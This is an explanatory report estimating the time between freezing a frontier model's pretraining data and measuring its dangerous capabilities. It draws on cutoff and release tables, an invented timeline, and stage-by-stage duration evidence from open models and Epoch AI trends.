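# The time lag between fixing a language model's pretraining data and measuring its capabilities

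## What happens between choosing a model's training data and testing what it can do?

A large language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text, and it acquires knowledge and skills in the process. The developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, choose most of that text before training starts. They can't properly measure whether the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network until training has ended. Several steps come in between, some lasting weeks or months, and each one reduces what the developer can still change.

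### From collection to release

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, the work happens in stages that often overlap and repeat. The stages usually follow the order below, though a developer may go back a step at almost any point.

Developers first gather web pages, computer code, books and scientific papers, then extract the text and delete duplicates. For Beam, a model that anyone can download, Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents left after deleting exact copies (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The collected data limits what the model can know, so it won't know about events that happened after the last web collection unless the developer adds newer material later.

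The developer composes the pretraining corpus from this stock. The corpus is the text and other data that a model learns from in its first and longest training stage. The data mix is the share of the corpus that comes from each source, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Reflection AI's mix, measured in tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), was about 35% English web pages, 35% code and 24% science, technology and mathematics. The mix also determines how often the model trains on the same material. Beam, for example, trained on its code 2.3 times on average.

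At this point the developer also decides what to leave out. Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous documents or passages from the corpus before the model learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that targeted knowledge relevant to biological weapons, used a simple filter. A blocklist of terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small trained classifier then judged those documents. One full pass took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Running a filter is therefore quick, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what it should catch.

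Developers try out these choices on small models. For *Olmo 3*, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained many models of 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each on 3 billion tokens in a different mix. They then fitted equations that predict test performance from the proportions of the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted result. They used that mix to train a model of 32 billion parameters, about a thousand times larger. Because some sources were still changing, and a collection of scientific PDFs arrived much later than the rest, they ran the procedure in three rounds, carrying over the earlier results each time. Developers thus choose and test the mix at the same time, until they have to settle on one.

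The corpus freeze is the point after which the developer no longer changes the main corpus and its filtering rules for a given run. Reflection AI made this freeze unusually explicit by compiling its whole data mixture into a fixed sequence, in the order the model would read it, and checking the proportions and the documents' origins before committing any chips. It describes the data as "frozen before the first step", although it also has a procedure for changing the part of the sequence the model has not yet reached.

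In the main pretraining run, thousands of chips process the corpus in batches and adjust the model's parameters after each one. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Towards the end, many developers switch to mid-training, also called annealing, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected or more recent body of data. Mid-training has no settled definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between two training stages that has less data than pretraining and more than the fine-tuning that follows. The share of tokens used in mid-training varies a good deal. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 1 trillion of 9 trillion for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models, whereas Reflection AI used a little under 1 trillion after a main run of almost 24 trillion. In the first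 and larger part of Beam's mid-training, 90% of the data were new to the model. Developers can choose such data after the corpus freeze, so the freeze fixes most of a model's pretraining data but not all of it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it usable, usually by combining instruction tuning (learning from examples of good answers), preference training (learning which of two answers people prefer) and reinforcement learning (repeated attempts at tasks, with a reward for success). Post-training leaves the pretraining data unchanged but greatly changes how the model uses what it learned from that data.

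The tests that matter most for safety come next. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could substantially help with serious harm. Their results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Reflection AI ran each of its biology tests three times at the highest reasoning setting and gave the model tools for the longer tasks. But three of its four tests of biological knowledge counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that had learned to decline such questions would score lower than its knowledge warrants. Some evaluations instead measure a model's general ability to work alone, for example by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Developers compare results with a capability threshold, a level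 of dangerous capability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed.

Release is the last step. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can still add safeguards or withdraw it after release, but a company that publishes the parameters, as Reflection AI did, cannot recall them.

### Defining the lag

The lag, written L, is the time from corpus freeze to the first dangerous capability result on the post-trained model:

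L = preparation + pretraining + post-training + testing

Preparation here covers only what happens between the data freeze and the first training step, such as compiling and checking the data and setting up the chips. Pretraining includes mid-training. Testing runs from the end of post-training to the first result.

The sum is exact only if the steps follow one another without gaps or overlaps, which they rarely do. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Adding up separately reported stage lengths then counts some weeks twice and overstates L. Idle time between stages makes the sum understate L. If a base model sits unused for three weeks until chips are available, L grows by three weeks but the reported stage lengths don't change.

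A larger source of disagreement is when the lag starts. It could start when the developer collected the last data, but that is rarely a single day. In the corpus that Ettinger and colleagues assembled, the Wikipedia text ends in March 2023, the mathematical web pages in September 2024 and the scientific PDFs in December 2024, so the choice of source moves the start by up to 21 months. The lag could also start when the developer decides on the filter rule. That date matters for hazardous material, but developers have little reason to announce it. Or the lag could start with the first token trained, a clear date that any training log records, but this leaves out preparation. Outsiders usually know none of these dates. They may know the knowledge cutoff, the date up to which a developer says a model's knowledge is reliable, or the training data cutoff, the latest date of the data used in training,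 which can be later than the knowledge cutoff.

The end of the lag is no easier to date than the start, because testers can examine a checkpoint before post-training is complete. Reflection AI did something close to this. It post-trained two models separately from the same base, one for general ability and one for safe behaviour, and then merged what they had learned into the final model. Outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model break its rules, tested versions of the safety model as well as the final checkpoint. Testing the safety model gave earlier findings, but they concerned a model that would never be released, and they bore more on its willingness to help than on its ability.

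The value of testing a model before post-training depends on what post-training does. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hold that pretraining supplies a model's capabilities and that post-training "simply elicits" them in a usable form. If so, a skilled tester could find dangerous capabilities in the base model, and the lag could end weeks earlier. But Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Reflection AI found that scores were still rising when it stopped adding reinforcement learning, though this does not refute Rathi and Radford, because the training may only have been drawing out more of what was already there. The dispute matters less to a developer who has to decide about a finished model, because on either account an ordinary test of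 the base model will give scores that are too low. This is why L ends at the post-trained model.

One could also wait for the developer's final decision on whether the model has reached a threshold. That takes longer, since the developer has to weigh many results together and often wants outside opinions. Reflection AI drew on its own tests and those of outside firms when it rated Beam "Limited" for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risk.

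### A worked calendar

The dates below are invented. They describe no real model, and the stage lengths are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Date (invented) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer collects the last data for the main corpus |
| 1 February | It decides the rule for filtering hazardous documents |
| 1 March | Corpus freeze |
| 15 March | The model trains on its first token |
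| 13 June | Pretraining, including mid-training, ends |
| 1 July | Testers try a half-finished checkpoint from post-training |
| 12 August | Post-training ends |
| 2 September | First dangerous capability result on the post-trained model |
| 23 September | Final determination |

Counted from the corpus freeze, preparation takes 14 days, pretraining 90, post-training 60 and testing 21:

L = 14 + 90 + 60 + 21 = 185 days

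Counting from the last data collected and keeping the same end point gives a lag of 241 days. The extra 56 days, a 30% increase, come entirely from the change in starting point.

Moving the end point as well makes the spread much wider. Counting from the first token to the July checkpoint test gives 108 days, while counting from the last data to the final determination gives 262. A developer could report either figure as the time between fixing the data and testing the model, so a figure for L without its start and end dates is close to useless for comparing developers.

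### Why the order matters for hazardous data

For most kinds of data, choosing early is only inconvenient, because the developer can add more later if the model turns out weak at, say, chemistry homework. Choosing early is a bigger problem for hazardous data, because a developer who leaves in too much cannot easily remove what the model learned from it.

In the invented calendar, the developer settles its filter rule on 1 February and learns what the model can do on 2 September, 213 days later. If the result is alarming, the thorough remedy is to tighten the filter and retrain from scratch. Even if the developer froze the new data that same day and every stage took as long as before, the next result would arrive on 5 March 2028. Few developers would accept that delay if they could repair the model they have.

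But Rathi and Radford conclude from earlier work that a capability is "extremely hard" to remove once a base model has it. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who gets around the refusal. Machine unlearning, a family of methods that try to erase particular knowledge after training, does better in ordinary use. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that adversarial users can bring the suppressed abilities back by prompting or further training. Ziosi and colleagues compare the appeal of acting on the training data to that of inherently safe design in engineering, where a product that lacks the hazard needs no guard around it.

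Developers must decide what to filter out of the pretraining data before they have a model to test. Small trial runs are little help. Ettinger and colleagues point out that models trained on a small scale can score no better than chance in mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so a test of weapons knowledge would probably find nothing in them either. Rathi and Radford could not afford models large enough to give a signal on real dangerous capabilities, so they studied medical knowledge as a stand-in. Filtering everything that looks suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because filters make mistakes and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, can degrade the rest of the corpus. Developers therefore have to rely on tests of earlier models and an estimate of how much more capable the next one will be.

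Reflection AI made such a choice with Beam, filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal information but leaving filters tailored to individual harms for later models. The finished model answered 48.5% of questions correctly on a test of routine molecular biology, where a score of 33% beats the median expert. Such questions are far removed from weapons work, and the company still rated the biological risk as Limited because it judged that Beam does not materially add to the threat from comparable models that anyone can already download. That judgement depends on the other available models as much as on Beam, so the company could not have made it with any confidence when it froze the corpus.

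## What do published cutoff dates reveal about the length of the lag?

Outsiders rarely know when a developer froze a corpus or got its first dangerous capability result. However, most developers state a knowledge cutoff for each model, and all of them announce its release. The interval between those two dates is the easiest proxy for L, though a rough one.

### Cutoffs and release dates

The table lists 18 models in order of knowledge cutoff. If both dates include a day, the last column gives the interval rounded to the nearest month. If either date lacks a day, the column gives the difference between calendar months, which can be wrong by up to a month in either direction.

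| Model | Developer | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | August 2023 | 4 March 2024 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1 October 2023 | 13 May 2024 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | January 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 2 |
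| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | May 2025 | November 2025 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 31 August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 31 August 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | January 2026 | April 2026 | 3 |
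| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 |

The dates are not equally trustworthy. Almost all of those for the Claude models come from their developer, Anthropic. Its Transparency Hub summarises each model (Anthropic, 2026), and its product pages, such as *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, add exact release days and the newest cutoffs. The exception is the release date of Claude 3 Opus, which comes from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study that tests what models know about dated events. The cutoff for GPT-6 Astra comes from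 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the news agency AFP reported the start of its rollout on 3 September.

The other OpenAI and Google dates come from a blog post for marketers, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). The post cites the developers' own documentation as its source, but at least one entry looks wrong. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a cutoff of August 2025 and a release in January 2026, while Anthropic gives May 2025 and February 2026. Release dates can be uncertain too. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the post gives 25 March 2025 and Pęzik and colleagues give 22 July, which may reflect different stages of release or a mistake. Google's short interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is somewhat doubtful for the same reason.

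Sixteen of the 18 intervals fall between two and seven months, and the median is four. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the longest interval, 16 months, but it shares its January 2025 cutoff with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 14 months earlier. GPT-5.4 also shares its cutoff with GPT-5.2. A developer can build several releases on one base model, so the interval for a later release may mostly measure the age of that base. Where models share a cutoff, the earliest release gives a better estimate of the lag. Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists a Claude Fable 5.2 with a June 2026 cutoff, but the table omits it because it lacks a release date.

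### Why the interval differs from L

Let C be the knowledge cutoff, F the corpus freeze, M the first dangerous capability result, and R the release. The lag is M − F, while the table measures R − C. The two are related by

L = (R − C) − (R − M) + (C − F)

R − M is the time between the first result and the release. Developers normally test before they release, so this term is normally positive and the published interval overstates the time to measurement, by an amount that outsiders don't know. In the invented calendar, the first result arrives three weeks before the final determination, and a real developer may then spend more weeks building safeguards or preparing the launch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company generally evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final decision on both the release candidate and the trend across those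 snapshots, so its first results must come some time before release.

The term C − F causes more trouble. A developer who freezes the main corpus and then adds newer text in mid-training moves C later without moving F. The published interval shrinks although the lag has not, so it understates the time since the developer fixed the main corpus.

The published interval can also be longer than L. If the developer adds no late data, C falls before F, because collection stops before cleaning and filtering are finished. Suppose the developer in the invented calendar releases its model on 23 September 2027, the day of its final determination. Without late data, the cutoff is 4 January, when collection ended, and the published interval is 262 days. If the developer adds enough web text from as late as 1 May during mid-training, it could state a cutoff of 1 May. The interval would then be 145 days,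 although L is 185 days in both cases.

### Knowledge cutoff and training data cutoff

Some developers publish a second date that partly reveals late additions to the training data. Anthropic gives both a training data cutoff and what it calls a reliable knowledge cutoff, and for several of its 2025 models the two were months apart. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the later dates below come from Anthropic's hub. For the other models, they come from its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and an earlier version of that page.

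| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Release | Months from knowledge cutoff | Months from training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | January 2025 | March 2025 | May 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
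| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 9 | 6 |

Part of the difference probably arises because people go on writing about an event for months or years, so text collected in July covers January more thoroughly than June. The amount of late text matters as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4 have the same January 2025 knowledge cutoff, although Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on web text up to July and Opus 4 on web text up to March. The four extra months did not move the date up to which Anthropic was willing to call a model's knowledge reliable. This would be expected if the newer text was a modest addition to an older corpus, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed that it was. If so, the knowledge cutoff is the better clue to the age of the main corpus, and the training data cutoff mainly dates the last addition.

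Even a developer's own dates can differ for the same model. Anthropic states on its hub that Claude Opus 4.5 was trained on public internet text up to May 2025, but on its older help page that the model was trained on data up until August. Both could be right if the August date covers other material, such as conversations from users who opted in or data that Anthropic generated itself. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hub gives the later date, July, for the internet text itself. An outsider therefore can't tell from a training data cutoff alone what kind of data it refers to.

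Since Claude Opus 4.7, the two cutoff dates have been the same wherever Anthropic gives both. This may be because Anthropic adds more data late, uses a newer main corpus, or reports the dates differently. Anthropic's models overview refers readers to the Transparency Hub for both cutoffs, but the hub's entries for Claude Fable 5.1 and every later model include neither.

### The case of Claude Opus 5

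Claude Opus 5 has one of the shortest intervals in the table, and Anthropic has published enough about the model's data to show why its cutoff can't be used to date the main corpus.

Anthropic's product page for Claude Opus 5 gives May 2026 as both the reliable knowledge cutoff and the training data cutoff, and 24 July as the release date. The gap is between 54 and 84 days, depending on when in May the cutoff fell. If the whole corpus dated from May, Anthropic would have had to pretrain, post-train and test the model in that time. The tests included five cyber evaluations, several sets of biology tasks and cyber-range exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In the invented calendar, pretraining alone takes 90 days. A very fast developer might fit all of this into 84 days, but the dates are much easier to explain if Anthropic fixed the main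 corpus well before May and added newer text afterwards. It may even have continued training an older base model, in which case most of the corpus would be older still.

A third document, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), gives a still later date. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish this kind of summary on an official template, which has a field for the latest date on which they acquired or collected data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the corpus combines many datasets with different cutoff dates, and that some of the data date from as late as July 2026. It gives the collection period for its web crawler, ClaudeBot, as March 2024 to July 2026. Anthropic put the model on the EU market on 23 July.

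So Anthropic collected some training data for Claude Opus 5 in the month it released the model, too late for a main corpus frozen before pretraining. The summary suggests that these data were used in post-training, because it also covers prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, chats and coding sessions from users who allowed their use, data from Anthropic employees' use of internal models, and synthetic data from other AI systems. Post-training uses material of this kind until shortly before release. If so, the general text ends in May, all the training data end in July, and the three documents agree. Anthropic does not confirm this, however, and the crawler dates could describe when ClaudeBot was running rather than which pages went into this model.

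The summary would be far more useful for dating the freeze if it listed a cutoff for each dataset. The cutoff for the dataset with the most tokens would set an earliest possible date for freezing the bulk of the corpus. Instead, Anthropic reports only that the corpus has more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which scores such summaries, gave this one a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The lab noted that Anthropic described no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The section on removing illegal content mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking but gives no dates, so readers can't tell when Anthropic settled its rules for hazardous biology text.

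Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic froze the main corpus at the end of January 2026 and got its first dangerous capability result at the start of July. L would be about five months, but the interval in the table would still be two months.

### Testing what a model knows

Outsiders can check a stated cutoff by asking the model about events with known dates and looking for the point where its answers fail.

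Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, built their test from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. They grouped the items by story and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then checked every question by hand and removed those a model could answer without having read the news, such as the date of a scheduled holiday. That left 1,713 questions, roughly seven for each week. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on a given morning in December 2024.

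Each model answers all the questions and may say that it doesn't know. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares each reply with the correct answer and awards 0, 1 or 2 points. To check these grades, two people also graded 500 of the answers. Their agreement with DeepSeek-V3, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 and 0.83.

The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and run a changepoint algorithm called PELT. It divides the sequence into segments and gives each a constant average. It searches for the division that minimises

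(misfit of the averages to the scores) + (penalty × number of breaks)

The penalty stops the algorithm from adding a break at every small fluctuation. Because the number of breaks is not fixed beforehand, a model can have several.

In the simplest cases, the method's estimate matches the developer's stated cutoff. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 1.7 out of 2 on events up to late 2024. The algorithm then found two breaks close together, in November 2024 and at the start of January 2025, and the stated cutoff is November 2024. For GPT-4o, it found a break in October 2023, the same month as OpenAI's stated cutoff. For other models, the break came earlier than the stated cutoff. The break for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was in September 2023, but the study lists its stated cutoff as July 2024.

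Claude Sonnet 4 had two partial cutoffs. Its average score was 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Across the same three periods, the share of questions it declined rose from 29% to 47% to 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. If so, this would be direct evidence that a recent published cutoff can be misleading because most of the pretraining data is older.

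The February 2023 break probably doesn't show when Anthropic froze its corpus. In the study's results, 13 of the 35 models have a break in that month, and they come from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Mistral. Nine companies are unlikely to have frozen their main corpora in the same month. Many of them may have drawn on the same public web collections, or the questions about later events may just be harder. A freeze that early would also have come more than two years before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.

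The late break is more believable, but it is also uncertain, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about anything after a stated date, even if it read about those events in pretraining. A model that declines 95% of the questions after December 2024 may reflect its post-training as much as its pretraining data, so the match with Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 is not fully independent evidence. The researchers record refusals for this reason. They also acknowledge that models sometimes guess right, since a question about a tennis semi-final has only two possible answers, and that the automatic marker makes mistakes. Such errors make a break less sharp but still visible. One model earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff.

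The test does not yet work for the newest models, because the questions described in the study stop in October 2025, before the cutoffs of every model in the lower half of the table except GPT-5.4.

### Has the interval narrowed since 2023?

Judging by knowledge cutoffs alone, the lag has shortened at two of the three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, the two models in the table with cutoffs in 2023, were each released seven months after their cutoff. The seven models with cutoffs in 2026 took between two and five months. In between, OpenAI's interval rose to ten months for GPT-5, then fell to three for GPT-5.2. Google's interval grew because the company kept January 2025 as its cutoff while releasing new models.

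The narrowing looks much weaker when Anthropic's interval is measured from the training data cutoff instead of the knowledge cutoff. Measured from the knowledge cutoff, the interval was four to eight months in 2025 and is two to four months for the latest models. Measured from the training data cutoff, it was already only two or three months for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and it has not narrowed since the spring of 2025. However, the knowledge cutoff, the date up to which Anthropic calls a model's knowledge reliable, now matches the training data cutoff.

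An interval can shrink because the work between freeze and release goes faster, which would shorten L, or because the developer adds newer text later in training, which leaves L unchanged. The published dates don't separate these causes, but the Claude Opus 5 documents show that late data explain at least part of the shrinkage.

For a model pretrained on a new corpus, the table supports an L of several months, but not a much more precise estimate. The two- and three-month intervals are probably too short, because they leave so little time for pretraining that the cutoff is likely to be later than the freeze. Sixteen months is certainly too long for Gemini 3.5 Flash if Google built it on the base of an earlier model. GPT-5's ten months is harder to judge. OpenAI may have waited a long time to start pretraining, trained and tested the model slowly, or held back a finished model, and only slow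 training and testing would lengthen L by the full amount.

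## How long do pretraining, post-training and testing each take?

According to OpenAI, most of GPT-4's pretraining data cuts off in September 2021, training finished in August 2022, and the model was released in March 2023. Training therefore finished 11 months after the data cutoff, and the release came seven months later. Developers rarely publish all three dates.

L covers some part of those 18 months. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, so the first findings may have come that autumn. OpenAI was probably still post-training the model then. If it froze the corpus soon after September 2021, L was between 11 and 18 months, and a later freeze would lower both figures. OpenAI may not have spent all of the 11 months on computation. *Empirical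 Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 student research programme, includes a second-hand claim by people associated with the open research group EleutherAI that OpenAI lengthened the training by switching chips partway through.

Developers now release models much faster than they did with GPT-4, which came out seven months after its training ended. Of the 18 models in the earlier table of cutoffs, 14 came out less than seven months after their knowledge cutoff. Outside testers now usually have days or weeks with a model.

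For these newer models, the stage lengths have to be estimated from open models, trends and testers' statements. Better disclosure would be of limited help. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, includes an indicator for the time taken to build the final model. A developer can meet it with a single figure, rounded to one significant digit, that need not separate the phases. An answer of "20 weeks" would be enough, even though it wouldn't show how much of that time was pretraining.

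### Pretraining

Ettinger and colleagues published an unusually detailed timeline for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Pretraining took 47 of the roughly 56 days between the first training step and the evaluation of the post-trained model. The main run covered 5.5 trillion tokens in 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and 35 days on 1,024, including the time lost to crashes. Mid-training added a day and a half, and a stage that taught the model to handle long documents added a day.

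Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is larger. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, put the main run for its 70-billion-parameter version at roughly three months in 2025. The number of tokens, the number of chips and the speed of each chip set the minimum length of a run:

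days = tokens ÷ (chips × tokens per chip per second × 86,400)

Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Coles and colleagues measured about 723 tokens per second per chip on 4,096 chips, so the formula gives 59 days. According to *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, a team whose setup already works could realistically finish in about 90 days on that many chips, including overheads, which is about 50% longer. For Olmo 3, at 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the formula gives 32 days on 1,024 chips, while the main run used the equivalent of 40 days on that many chips.

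Coles and colleagues describe several causes of delay. A bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing machines. The kernel's maintainers had patched it in 2022, but the newest version approved for the supercomputer still contained it. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage until the team moved the training data to faster drives. A faulty software library made jobs that used many chips almost certain to crash at start-up. This was the centre's first model on such a scale. A company that regularly trains large models would presumably lose less time.

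Many developers report how much training cost instead of how many days it took. Ettinger and colleagues cite the $5.576 million in chip time that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take 57 days on 2,048 chips or 28 days on 4,096. A reported cost is therefore little help in estimating training time unless the developer also gives the number of chips.

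A developer can also avoid most of a pretraining run by continuing an old one. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe making the new 70-billion-parameter version by training the 2025 model on 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. At the speed of the original run, 4,096 chips would process these in about eight days. But 15 of the model's 17 trillion pretraining tokens would still come from the first version's corpus, so the lag is short only for the new material.

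Frontier models use far more training computation than these. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how quickly their training runs are getting longer. It used the 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by training computation at publication and for which it had an estimate of training time. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, then repeated the fit on random resamples of the data to see how much the slope varied. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), which means it doubled roughly every two years.

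The sample leaves out any developer whose training times nobody could estimate. The dates are also slightly late, because weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, as Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis of chips. A constant delay would shift the line without changing its slope, but the slope would be a little off if developers have been releasing finished models faster over time.

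Epoch AI also argues that this growth has an economic limit. Suppose a developer must finish by a deadline T and can choose the starting date S. Starting later leaves less time to train, but better chips and better algorithms will be available by then. Let H(S) be the useful computation per dollar that each month of training yields if the run starts at S. The whole run then yields

(T − S) × H(S)

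If H grows at a steady rate g, this product is largest when the run lasts 1/g. While more time than that remains, waiting a week gains more from better technology than it loses in training time, but after that point waiting loses more than it gains.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year. The combined growth rate is g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4 per year, so the longest sensible training run is 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This is Epoch AI's median estimate, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide largely because algorithmic progress is hard to measure; Epoch AI's range for it is twofold to sixfold a year. On these figures, training runs would reach the limit in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029) if their length keeps growing on trend.

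*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* directly tests an earlier version of this model, using the 95 training runs out of 746 for which the necessary information was available. If developers chose their dates as the model assumes, they would train on recent chips, but the average run used a chip about two and a half years old. Longer runs also yielded more computation per dollar, which would not happen if developers had already chosen the best length. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because the analysis counted the full purchase price of the chips as a cost of each run. That makes any longer run look cheaper per unit of computation, although in practice developers keep their chips and reuse them.

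The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how developers have chosen the length of their runs. That seems right, since developers are also in a hurry to release and don't buy a new cluster for each model. But the post does not reject the limit. The longest run in its data lasted six months, and a crude extrapolation gives 6.6 months for the longest run in 2030. A pretraining run of much more than nine months is therefore unlikely by two different methods, though neither rules it out.

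The trend is harder to reconcile with the published cutoffs. If training time reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 and grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would be about seven months in October 2026. Yet every model in the earlier table with a 2026 cutoff came out two to five months after that cutoff. This could be because developers added data late, continued training an older base model, or stopped lengthening their runs and added chips instead. Epoch AI mentions the last of these as one possible response to the limit. Its interval for the crossover date begins in August 2025, so training time may already have stopped growing.

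Adding chips shortens a training run less than proportionally. In tests of the Apertus model on 32 to 4,096 chips, Coles and colleagues found that the largest setup was about 80% as efficient as the smallest, because chips spend more of their time exchanging results as their number grows.

### Preparation

The mechanical part of data preparation is short. Coles and colleagues report that converting the whole Apertus dataset into tokens before training took about 60 node-hours (a node is a group of four chips), so a few dozen nodes could do it in an afternoon. The output filled 63 terabytes. The conversion slowed the shared storage, so the team had to plan it around other users.

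Getting thousands of chips to work together reliably takes longer. The Apertus campaign began in early 2025 and ended with the release in September. The main run took three months, which leaves roughly three to five months for preparing the machine, post-training and testing. Coles and colleagues do not report how long each of these took.

Most trial runs happen before the corpus freeze, so they don't count towards L. Ettinger and colleagues worked out their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. They say the 56 days mostly reflect the use of a finished recipe, without research ideas that could have lengthened the schedule substantially. A developer who is still testing new training methods after the freeze would need longer.

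How long data preparation takes does not appear to be public for any frontier model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the sources, deduplication and filtering of its training data but gives no dates. Any value for preparation included in L is therefore an assumption.

### Post-training

Post-training took nine days for the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, with much of the work repeated. For instruction tuning, Ettinger and colleagues ran four versions side by side for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes at each step), then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. Preference training took only 18 hours of computation, but this was spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to crashes. Ettinger and colleagues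 say they repeated work because developers can't yet work out from theory which settings will suit a given base model.

After the release, the developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. This extended post-training from nine days to 30. The extension used only about 12% as many chip-hours as the main pretraining run, but it took nearly half as long as the whole of pretraining. A developer's statement that post-training used a small share of the computation is therefore poor evidence that it was quick.

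Coles and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is more complex and less stable than pretraining because it has to run and grade several copies of the model while training continues. Human work can also cause delays. Before instruction tuning, the Apertus team asked volunteers to label a sample of the data, used the labels to choose an automatic classifier, and only then filtered the full set.

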